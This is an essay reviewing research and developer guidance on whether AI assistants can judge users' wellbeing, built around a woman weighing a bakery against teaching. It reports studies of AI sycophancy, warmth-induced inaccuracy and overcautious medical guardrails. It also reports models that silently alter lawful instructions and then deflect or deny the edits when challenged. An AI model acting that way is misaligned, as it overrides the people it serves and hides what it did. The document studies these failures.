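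Developers train a model by reinforcing the answers they prefer, much as the firm rewards the consultant with a bonus. But a trained model keeps its tendencies after the training ends, whereas that consultant stops wanting his clients to thrive when the firm stops paying. In this respect the assistant is more like the retired consultant, who was pleased by the bakery's prize but felt nothing for Nadia.

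If functional care is all Nadia can get, she loses something, because nobody will be sorry for her if the bakery fails. But she may lose less as someone seeking advice than as a sister, because her brother's feelings never improved his forecasts. They helped his advice by giving him a reason to look at her closely, make the two phone calls and think again. An assistant that did those things without any feeling would be the better adviser on the lease. An assistant that only used affectionate words would not love her as he does, and would give her no other reason to listen.

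### Competence and alignment

Manzini and colleagues propose a way of judging assistants that doesn't depend on whether they have feelings. A user trusts both the assistant and the company that develops it, and she needs to consider both competence and alignment. Alignment means that the interests, values or incentives of the assistant, developer and user fit together. Nadia might ask the following questions.

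| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | Can it tell how running a bakery would go for her? | Does it aim at her good or at her approval? |
| The developer | Can the company find and correct its errors about people like her? | Does the company gain when she does well or when she keeps talking? |

The division separates two failures that look alike to the person getting the advice. If the assistant tells her to stay because it misread the lease, it lacks competence. If it praises the bakery because people tend to rate praise highly, it is misaligned, even if it knows enough about bakeries to advise her well. The second failure is sycophancy, which means agreement or praise that the evidence doesn't justify, and the friend who admires every plan is sycophantic too.

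Some misjudgements don't fit neatly into either category. Suppose the developers sincerely believe that security is good for people and train the assistant to favour it. The assistant then does what they intended for users' benefit, but it advises Nadia badly. The developers were incompetent judges of what is good for her, so the assistant has a fixed aim that she doesn't share. The same puzzle arises with her brother, who might want whatever is good for her or might just want her to keep her salary.

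She could test him by showing him evidence, but the test is less informative with an assistant, because a sycophantic one will change its advice whether or not she has a good point. She would do better to vary what she tells it. The news that the school would rehire her should affect its advice, but the news that she is getting annoyed should not.

No user can fill in the whole table this way. Manzini and colleagues want evidence from the design of assistants, how companies run themselves and outside governance. They also describe confidence that rests on external rules. A patient who knows nothing of a surgeon's motives can still go to the hospital, because professional standards and the law make the surgeon likely to treat her properly. Nadia is in a similar position with a company whose staff she will never meet.

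### What Anthropic asks of Claude

In January 2026, Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, of the character and conduct it wants from its assistant Claude. The company uses the document in training. It wants Claude's helpfulness to come from "deep and genuine care for users' overall flourishing", without paternalism or dishonesty. Anthropic describes Claude in human terms partly because it expects the model to reason with human concepts, and it leaves open whether Claude has any kind of consciousness.

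Claude should give appropriate weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as to what they want now. For example, if a user says their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, Claude might consider whether to mention the stress. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is unwise, it can voice its concern but should then try to fix the bug the way the user wants.

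Anthropic warns against trying to make people rely on Claude when this doesn't serve them. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude can just write it. The case is different if they have said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. When someone turns to Claude for emotional support, it can provide this while showing that it cares about them having other people to turn to.

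This standard is close to the theory that a person's good is what she would want if she were fully informed, and it has the same practical weakness: somebody has to predict what she would endorse. Nadia might endorse leaving her accounts to the assistant but not her career, and this is easier to predict if the assistant asks her.

Askell and Carlsmith also offer the model something besides its own theory of a good life, which is what people have learned about being a good presence in someone else's life. People generally regard flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful, while they see honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of real care. It is sensible to fall back on these judgements because hedonists and their critics can agree about most of them. An assistant that followed them wouldn't treat Nadia as her friend does, but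 they wouldn't settle whether she should open a bakery.

### What OpenAI asks of GPT

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced that the document now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant norms and doing work that people can rely on. This is functional care, since a model could do all of it without feeling anything.

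Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to advice, in which OpenAI describes two ways a model can go wrong. A model that follows instructions only literally, or seeks immediate approval, fails people in cases they didn't foresee. But one that "privately decides" what someone really wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model should therefore consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. If a man is about to send an angry email, the model can raise the possibility that he may regret it later, but it must not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made.

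Nadia's brother makes this mistake when he tells her that she would stay if she knew what he knows. He may be right, but until she has heard what he knows and thought it over, he is only predicting what she would choose.

OpenAI's earlier document *our approach to the model spec* gives a reason for caution besides the risk of error. OpenAI doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be adjudicating morality very broadly. The same argument applies to a person's own good. A company whose models acted on its view of a good life would be deciding what a good life is for a great many people at once, though philosophers have not settled that question.

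The two developers ask for much the same behaviour in an ordinary conversation. If Nadia asked for help with a letter of resignation, both would want the model to mention a serious risk she seemed to have missed and then help with the letter. They differ more in how they try to produce that behaviour. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and regrets that OpenAI dropped sections on loving humanity and being curious. Anthropic lists wellbeing among the things Claude should weigh for itself, which gives the model more room to notice a need that no rule mentions, but also to imagine a need the user doesn't have.

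### When the model is wrong about her

Suppose the assistant overestimates how much Nadia values security. Under OpenAI's guidance, the error should show up in something it tells her, perhaps that she may miss her pension. She can answer that she has thought about it and doesn't mind. Being able to reply protects her well against a single mistake, but less well against a bias in what the assistant chooses to raise, because she can't respond to a consideration it never mentions.

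Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. This complaint seems to apply to the angry email, since almost everyone agrees that sleeping on it is wise. There is no such agreement about a secure job and a bakery, and a model can't learn from the email example which overlooked consequences are worth a teacher's attention.

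Anthropic relies partly on similar protections. It says Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and voice disagreement instead of acting on it. If Claude helps with only part of a task, it should say so, and it should never pass off a deliberately weaker effort as its best. This openness matters because Claude may adjust its help for the sake of someone's wellbeing. If it wrongly concluded that Nadia was relying on it too much and quietly gave her less thorough answers, she would have no way to correct the mistake.

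Both companies also want people to be able to oversee and correct their models. Anthropic gives this priority even over the model's own ethical judgement, because training is imperfect and may leave a model with mistaken views or flawed values. Such oversight does little for Nadia on the evening she asks, but it could help more with errors that no single user can see. If an assistant is slightly too cautious with everybody, each person gets one piece of cautious advice, which may look reasonable. A developer might find the pattern by comparing thousands of conversations with what happened afterwards.

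Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as described, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, measured one kind of shortfall by giving 15 models 145 clear, lawful instructions from business users, such as to draft agreed payment terms, and counting how often each model weakened or altered an instruction without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models did so in 5.8% of cases overall, and the highest rate among them was 13.8%.

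These were work orders rather than requests for personal advice, and the figures don't show that Anthropic's concern for users' wellbeing caused the changes. But both developers' guidance should prevent silent changes, which are worse for the user than open mistakes. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes over four turns of conversation, the model admitted in 75.4% of cases that it had substituted its own judgement, though such an admission helps only a user who has already spotted the change. In a further 20%, it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats.

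### The language of care

The Oxford article gives three reasons to worry when companies describe their products in terms of care. The first is "care-washing", in which caring words disguise conduct that serves the company. People who feel cared for may use an assistant more and tell it more about themselves, and the company can profit from both, though sometimes the caring thing would be to discourage them from using it. Second, Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues fear that if people come to accept that technology can care, they will expect less of care and find the absence of other people more acceptable. Third, they point out that societies have long undervalued the people who look after children, the sick and the old, most of them women. Powerful companies may now claim the moral authority of carers while carers get even fewer resources.

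The charge of care-washing is about motives, and the charge alone doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI is insincere. The article also gives little argument that AI doesn't care, beyond appealing to what anyone who has given or received care knows. But its concern about the words is sound even if the companies are sincere. "I care about you" is an even poorer signal of good judgement than "trust me", since Nadia learns nothing about a brother's grasp of leases even when he says it truthfully. An assistant can easily say it to everyone, including people who tend to mistake kindness for knowledge.

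The paper calls for named risks, minimum standards and independent oversight, and for caregiving communities to help set them. Such standards would have to test an assistant's conduct, so a company could not meet them by making the assistant sound warmer.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) suggests what some of that conduct might be. It is an exploratory note based on a couple of days' work, and its author calls the conclusions very tentative. The author imagined people asking for advice on important decisions, wrote the answers an assistant ought to give, and compared these with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The assistants often gave detailed analysis when they should have recognised that they knew too little to be useful. They rarely asked whether the person was going about the decision in the right way.

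The note proposes text in which the model is "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". The model should ask about the person's situation, look for options between the two being considered, and give a recommendation if the person wants one and the model knows enough. In one scenario, a restless product manager at a bank is thinking of starting a company. When the model asks why he is restless, he says his work is monotonous and he wants something more meaningful. The model warns him not to assume that starting a company will fix this, since many founders find that life monotonous too. If asked about the bakery, such an assistant might find out whether Nadia is tired of teaching or only of her current school, and whether she could first try working in a bakery for a month.

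This way of advising suits an adviser who may be wrong, because it brings out facts that could correct him. One of its tests, whether the user would thank the model now or in hindsight for reframing her question, is less helpful. Since Nadia might end up glad of either choice, her predicted thanks would justify steering her in either direction. The author also wants the model to mention, openly and as a separate point, benefits to society that the user hasn't asked about. That may be good moral advice, but it isn't prudential advice, and labelling it separately lets her see the difference.

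### When a guess about her preferences beats her orders

Both developers tell their models not to act on a private guess about the user. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues mathematically that acting on such guesses can be better for her. The paper uses "robot" for any autonomous system.

In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to do something, and each time the robot chooses whether to obey. Both aim to satisfy her preferences, which she knows and the robot has to learn from her orders. Each option *a* has a list of features, φ(*a*), such as pay and hours, and θ is the list of weights she gives them. The value of the option to her is θ·φ(*a*), the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. She makes bad mistakes less often than small ones. The probability that she orders *a* is proportional to exp(θ·φ(*a*)/β), where a larger β means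 she makes more mistakes.

The robot estimates θ from her orders so far and picks the option with the highest estimated value. Milli and colleagues define its autonomy advantage as

Δ = E[value of the robot's choice − value of what she ordered],

where E stands for the average to expect. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. If the robot's model of her is correct and it makes the best use of the evidence, its advantage is never negative, because obeying is one of the things it could have chosen to do. The advantage is positive unless she never makes mistakes. In the long run, such a robot obeys only the orders that are best by her own standards. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually gain for her, though it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

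All this assumes that the robot's list of features contains everything Nadia cares about. Suppose it contains only pay, and she can choose among jobs that pay 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 a year. If she likes money, the third job is best, and if she dislikes it, the first is. Whatever weight she gives to pay, the middle job can't beat both of the others. If she tells the robot to choose the middle job because she would be her own boss there, the robot can only treat the order as a mistake, and it will overrule her.

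Milli and colleagues simulated robots with wrong lists of what a person cares about. A robot whose list included irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than a purely obedient robot. A robot whose list left out things the person cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could leave her worse off than a machine that simply did as she said. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

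They also found a way for a robot to detect that its own model may be wrong. A robot that estimates θ by finding the weights that make her orders most probable should nearly always agree with her first order, since it has no other evidence about her. The robot can obey for a trial period and check how often its estimate would have agreed. If it disagrees too often, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, a robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

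The check is good advice for brothers like Nadia's. If her choices keep looking senseless to him, he can conclude that she is bad at choosing or wonder what she cares about that he has overlooked. He always prefers the first explanation, which lets him keep overruling her.

Two features of the model limit what it shows about advice. First, it measures success by the person's preferences and assumes that she knows them. Nadia may not know how a bakery would suit her, and getting what she prefers may not be what is good for her. Second, the robot must either obey or disobey, whereas an adviser can tell Nadia what he thinks and let her weigh it against whatever his list left out. This gives her much of the benefit of his guess without the risk that he acts on it alone, which supports OpenAI's rule that its AI model should raise a consideration and leave the decision to the user.

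Later work has concentrated on assistants that disobey to prevent harm, as a guide dog does when it refuses to step into traffic. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes Mirsky and Stone's procedure for systems such as guide robots. It includes checking whether carrying out a command would fit the person's immediate and wider goals before overriding it. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) models a human leader who gives orders and an assistant who has different information. One result is the "safety trap", in which the assistant avoids harm indefinitely but never achieves what the person wanted, and Nadia's brother has kept her in something similar since she was eighteen.

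### Assistants as fiduciaries

Several writers want AI assistants, or the companies behind them, to have fiduciary duties like those of solicitors and investment advisers. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call an AI system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, disclose any that remain, and put users' interests first. They think a loyal assistant could be more faithful than a human professional because it presumably has no salary or pride of its own to protect.

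Erickson proposes fiduciary duties for conversational assistants. An assistant advising on small-business loans would have to disclose any money its company took from payday lenders. Assistants would also have to keep confidences, admit uncertainty and avoid prolonging conversations against the user's interests. Erickson expects them to make honest mistakes, as people expect parents to, and recognises that an assistant devoted to someone's best interests might become overbearing. A user who asks about vaping should still get information, perhaps with a warning. How far an assistant should intervene may depend on how severe, likely and sudden the harm is, and on whether it affects anyone else.

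Duties like these could hold companies to promises they now make voluntarily. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to foster excessive engagement, but it also describes Claude as central to its commercial success. Without a legal duty of loyalty, a user can only hope that Anthropic will put the first aim ahead of the second when they conflict.

How much this would improve the advice depends on how good the adviser's judgement is. When the expert on commission said "leave", Nadia's probability that leaving was better rose only from 35% to 48%. If he became loyal and always gave his sincere opinion, which is right 90% of the time, the same advice would raise it to 83%. If an adviser with the same conflict of interest were right only 60% of the time, his advice to leave would raise it to 38%, or to 45% if he became loyal. Nadia should therefore change her mind if the loyal expert tells her to leave,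 but if the loyal adviser with poor judgement does, she should still think she would probably be better off staying.

Loyalty still helps when an adviser is wrong, because his mistakes don't cover for someone else's profit and he has no financial reason to resist correction. But a loyal assistant also needs a sound way to find out what serves its user. Aguirre and colleagues would ideally have it learn users' values from the preferences their choices reveal, and ask them for input as needed. But choices are uncertain evidence of values. Nadia has chosen to keep teaching every year for over a decade, and a loyal assistant that took this as proof of how much she values security would tell her to stay.

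## What happens to people who take advice from AI

If an assistant told Nadia to stay at the school, she might well stay. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments on how often people follow AI advice and how they fare afterwards.

When an assistant gives bad advice, the cause may be a failure of aim, like the flattering friend's, or a failure of judgement, like the brother's. A researcher can tell them apart by changing what the user would like to hear, but not what is true or good for her, and checking whether the answer changes. Few researchers designed their experiments to do this, so many of the results fit both explanations.

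### Whether people follow the advice and feel better

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Participants chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about their situation. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem in that area with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers also varied whether the model had detailed safety instructions, whether it gave practical steps or general guidance, and whether it had access to the participant's personal details and answers.

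About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Personalisation raised the share who followed advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice, and even among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed it.

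The effects on wellbeing were much smaller. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into a single score and compared how much it had changed in each group by the follow-up.

| Comparison after two to three weeks | Difference in wellbeing (95% interval) | Groups assigned at random? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice against hobby chat | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) | Yes |
| Personalised against unpersonalised advice | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) | Yes |
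| Personalised advice against hobby chat | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) | Yes |
| Detailed against minimal safety instructions | No clear difference | Yes |
| Practical steps against general guidance | No clear difference | Yes |
| Followed personal advice against did not | +0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) | No |
| Followed hobby advice against did not | +0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) | No |

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed hobbies, perhaps because thinking about one's problems is unpleasant. The gap had closed by the follow-up. Personalised advice did better than unpersonalised advice, but no better than a chat about hobbies. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed advice may simply have been readier to make changes in their lives.

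The trial shows that a general-purpose assistant can influence what people do, or at least what they report doing. It is much weaker evidence about whether GPT-4o misjudged their interests. The average effect could be near zero if the advice was right for half of them and wrong for the other half, if it was sound but too modest to matter, or if it needed longer to work. A teacher who resigned on the model's advice, for example, would probably still be working out her notice three weeks later. The trial had no group that talked to a friend or to no one, so it can't show whether GPT-4o was better than either.

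The researchers trained a second model on professionals' ratings to screen every message for dangerous advice before participants saw it. On later review, 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful, and without the screening they would have reached 22 people. But a screen like this wouldn't catch advice that is safe for most people and wrong for the person who gets it, such as telling someone to keep a secure job they would be better off leaving.

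The model's overall level of sycophancy did not predict whether people followed its advice. In a later exploratory analysis of separate kinds of sycophancy, people followed the advice more often when the model flattered them or sought their approval. This may be because people who invite flattery are also more likely to take advice.

### Newer models and other settings

The 75% figure rests on what people reported, which is one reason to be careful with it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes a test with money at stake, using ChatGPT-5.5. Of the 572 participants, some acted as advisers, and the rest entered a lottery for £97 and decided how to split the prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human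 advice, but neither changed how much they gave.

This doesn't contradict the British trial, because giving to charity is a moral choice that people may already have firm views about. Those who received advice had also stated a preference before the conversation and may have wanted to stick to it. Still, the charity result shows that people can like an assistant's advice without acting on it.

Later results on personalisation have also been mixed. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. After the first session, people using either personalised version were less inclined to take its advice than people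 using the unpersonalised one. The difference shrank over the week, most clearly for the version with the profile.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may seem presumptuous if it appears to know someone before they have built any rapport. But the version with a memory had no stored information about people on the first day, so the instructions to personalise may have put them off, rather than the personal information.

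A chatbot built for a particular problem may help more than a general one. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that a single session with a chatbot designed to change people's beliefs about a breakup reduced their distress, and that the reduction lasted. Among users, 61.7% reported a sudden insight during the session, compared with 19.3% of those who only completed a survey in an app. Part of the benefit could have come from having any conversation at all, a possibility the British trial included its hobby group to rule out. The designers also knew in advance what their users needed, whereas an assistant talking to Nadia has to work that out.

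### Advice that strangers think will help

Researchers can ask others to judge the advice instead of waiting to see how people fare. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they collected the most popular human reply, another highly rated one, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 judges had jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, counselling and fitness coaching, and didn't know who had written each reply.

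The judges rated both GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the human replies on every quality they were asked about, including warmth and likely effectiveness. The models' lead grew when the judges imagined the person following each piece of advice for several months. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. If the judges were right, making a model less eager to please doesn't by itself make it a better adviser.

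But the first judges were only predicting whether the advice would help. None of them had met the people who wrote the posts, and nobody tried the advice. They may also have favoured longer replies. In a second study, 49 new judges compared edited versions of the advice. The popular human replies ranked first for overall effectiveness after an AI model edited them freely, which raised their average length from 113 words to 317. They ranked last when the model followed the first judges' suggestions and kept them to about 120 words. GPT-4o's edited replies ranked first for long-term benefit.

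So the study is good evidence that AI advice looks better than popular advice from strangers online. The judges would probably rate the AI's advice above that of Nadia's brother too, because he is curt and repeats himself, but they couldn't tell whether he was right about her.

### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy is the failure of aim that researchers have studied most. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models approve of what users have done or plan to do. They tested the models between March and August 2025. The paper's 2025 preprint lists all 11, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

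On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. One of the three sets of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

That figure is weak evidence that the models were trying to please. They had to choose between two verdicts, so a model that chose at random would also have sided with about half the posters. The figure shows only that the models judged these cases badly, or at least differently from Reddit's users. The results for ordinary requests for advice are better evidence, because there the models could answer freely and still approved far more often than people did. Even so, a model might approve that often because it judges everyone leniently. One way to test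 this would be to have both parties to a quarrel describe it separately to the same model. If the model told each of them that they were right, it would be hard to explain that by leniency.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such approval affects people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and the other to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". After eight rounds of conversation, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people read imaginary conflicts and a single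 reply.

Participants also rated the approving replies as better, trusted the model more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. This gives developers a reason not to reduce sycophancy, and they may unintentionally increase it if they train models on users' ratings.

A friendly tone made no difference to participants' judgements about the conflict. Thinking that a reply came from a person rather than an AI made no difference either, although participants trusted those replies more. Nadia therefore can't protect herself from sycophancy just by choosing a blunter assistant or remembering that it is a machine, because its effect on her judgement depends on whether it takes her side.

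The researchers chose the model's aim in these experiments, so the results show what can happen when a model has the wrong aim, but not how often users' interests suffered. There was no neutral version of the model, and the disapproving version condemned people whether or not they deserved it, so someone who had been right might have left ready to apologise for nothing. Willingness to apologise is also primarily a moral outcome, though losing a brother over a quarrel would usually be bad for Nadia too.

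*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with a total of 3,075 participants. By the end of one three-week study, users of a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to turn to it for personal advice as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-life social contact. When people could choose between response styles, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

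This last result is fairly direct evidence that pleasing people can differ from advising them well, since the users themselves distinguished the two. It also suggests a harm that can't be seen in any single answer. If Nadia stops asking her brother and the bakers, she loses the people most likely to tell her something she doesn't want to hear.

Akbulut and colleagues found something similar with chatbots they had not made sycophantic. After five days, people whose chatbot either had a memory or knew nothing about them were less comfortable than before asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot worked from a questionnaire were about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it is hard to be sure the chatbots caused the decline.

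### Four weeks with a friendly model

A model can also please people by acting like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that corresponded to seeking a relationship. They made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting this pattern to different degrees. The friendliest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

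Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday, either about personal matters or about politics. At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. They never rated the friendly versions as more helpful.

Users of the friendly versions were sadder when conversations ended than users of the cold ones, and this difference grew over the month. They also became keener on having an AI companion in future. Of all participants, 23% came to want the conversations more while liking them less. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern.

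None of this improved their mental health or their social lives. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed, because their emotional health was about the same as that of a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single conversation, while people who discussed politics had better emotional health than that group. This comparison is weaker because Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

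The experiment shows why a developer might end up with the wrong aim, though it didn't test advice and can't show whether the model misjudged anyone's problems. Developers often train models on people's reactions to short conversations, when a friendly manner is most appealing. A developer who sincerely wanted users to do well, but judged what was good for them by those first reactions, would overrate friendliness, and the model would learn the wrong aim from that mistake.

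Llama-3.1-70B is far smaller than the leading models, but the experiment may still be relevant to them. When the researchers scored the friendliness of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the newer ones scored higher. The typical 2025 model scored between the unaltered Llama and the moderately friendly version, which people liked most and became most attached to.

### Whether a warm manner makes a model less accurate

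People who want Nadia to trust them often speak warmly, and developers train assistants to do the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how this training affects a model's answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

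Training the models to be warmer was meant to change only their manner, but it also made them less accurate. On questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. On medical questions alone, the increase was 8.6 points.

The researchers then added a sentence to each question about the user's feelings, their relationship with the model, or how much depended on the answer. When the user was sad, the gap in error rate between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 percentage points. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was about 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and then agrees that the Earth is flat.

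This experiment comes closer than the others to separating aim from judgement. Whether the Earth is flat doesn't depend on how anyone feels, so a model that answers differently when the user is sad is responding to something other than the evidence. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the smallest did noticeably worse on one of them. The models seem to have kept most of their knowledge but used it less when the truth was unwelcome.

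Yet a wish to please can't easily explain all the errors. The warm models also did worse on plain questions, where users had expressed no feeling or opinion to respond to. Their answers were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Perhaps people write less carefully when they write warmly, and the models learned the two habits together.

To check whether retraining itself lowered accuracy, the researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models were about as accurate as the originals, or in one case more accurate. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also lowered accuracy, but the effect was weaker and less consistent.

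Nadia shouldn't conclude that a cold adviser is always better. The test questions had definite answers, unlike whether to open a bakery. Still, Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs that the warm models also approved too readily of users' conduct when giving personal advice. All five models date from 2024, and a developer could train a newer one on examples of people who are kind and still disagree, as good therapists do. But a warm manner isn't evidence that an assistant knows what is good for her, and in these models it was a reason to check the answer.

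### Caution, stereotypes and unequal advice

Developers can also give a model the wrong aim by making it too careful. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a healthcare field experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot. Only 17% of them used it, but patients with access were less satisfied on average, found it harder to communicate with their doctors and were less inclined to follow medical advice. The paper attributes the direction of the chatbot's effects to defensive guardrails, the cautious habits its developers trained into it, and notes that developers' objectives may differ from those of a health system.

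Such a chatbot is more like a brother who advises caution partly to spare himself worry than like a flatterer. It is less clear whether the patients were worse off, because patients may sometimes be right to question a doctor's advice.

Financial advice is easier to check, because researchers can estimate what would happen to someone who followed it. In *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, Blumberg (2026) describes research for Stanford's business school by Tim de Silva and colleagues. The researchers asked 1,000 people to write down what they would ask an AI about saving, spending and investing. They then put those questions to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on behalf of simulated people, who followed the advice through a lifetime of pay changes, job losses and stock market falls.

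Most of the models' advice was good. It was to save more, keep an emergency reserve and invest in shares, and many of the simulated people retired with more than a million dollars. The advice on adjusting spending after a job loss was worse, and the spending recommended for retired people would use up their savings too slowly.

The quality of the advice also depended on who was asking. People who knew little about finance gave the models less information, and following the advice left them nearly $50,000 poorer by the age of 60. People new to asking AI about money ended up nearly $100,000 behind more experienced users. Women received advice that would leave them nearly $60,000 poorer than men by retirement. They more often used words such as "family" and "loan", and the models steered them towards safe savings, while men more often wrote "portfolio" or "crypto" and got bolder advice.

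These look mostly like failures of judgement. A model with little information about someone has to guess, and its guesses harm some people more than others. But the influence of users' wording makes this explanation less certain, since a model that recommends bold investments to a man who mentions crypto may be telling him what he hopes to hear.

The models also recommended fewer shares to women even when men's and women's questions were identical. A tendency to please the user doesn't obviously explain this, because the women hadn't asked for anything different. The recommendations seem to reflect an assumption about women in general, like the employer's assumption that hard tasks would frustrate the women on his staff. The researchers say the difference could come from bias in the training data, or from reasonable assumptions about women's longer lives and greater caution. Longer lives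 are a doubtful reason for recommending fewer shares, since someone with a longer retirement to pay for might need more growth from her savings.

A woman who would lie awake whenever the market fell might be better off with less money if it meant she slept better. But a model would need evidence that this is true of her before advising her on that basis. Nadia could check whether a model is assuming it because she is a woman by asking about the bakery twice, once as herself and once as a man with the same savings and plan.

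## What assessing a user's wellbeing would require

Nadia could learn that an assistant treats women differently by asking it the same question twice, but this wouldn't show her which answer is right for her. To judge that, the assistant would need a standard of wellbeing, or a way to advise people who disagree about the standard. It would need evidence about her from more than one conversation, a decision about how far ahead to look, and a measure of how her life is going. It would also need feedback that reveals its errors and a rule for when to say it cannot judge. Nadia's brother lacks several of these too, but he is advising only his sister, while the assistant advises many people.

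### A standard, or a way to advise without one

Suppose an assistant correctly predicts that Nadia would enjoy working in the bakery less than teaching, but would be prouder of the work and would develop abilities that teaching doesn't use. It still can't judge which life would be better for her without a view about how much enjoyment, pride and developing new abilities each matter. Developers tell their models to consider users' long-term wellbeing without specifying how to weigh such things against each other.

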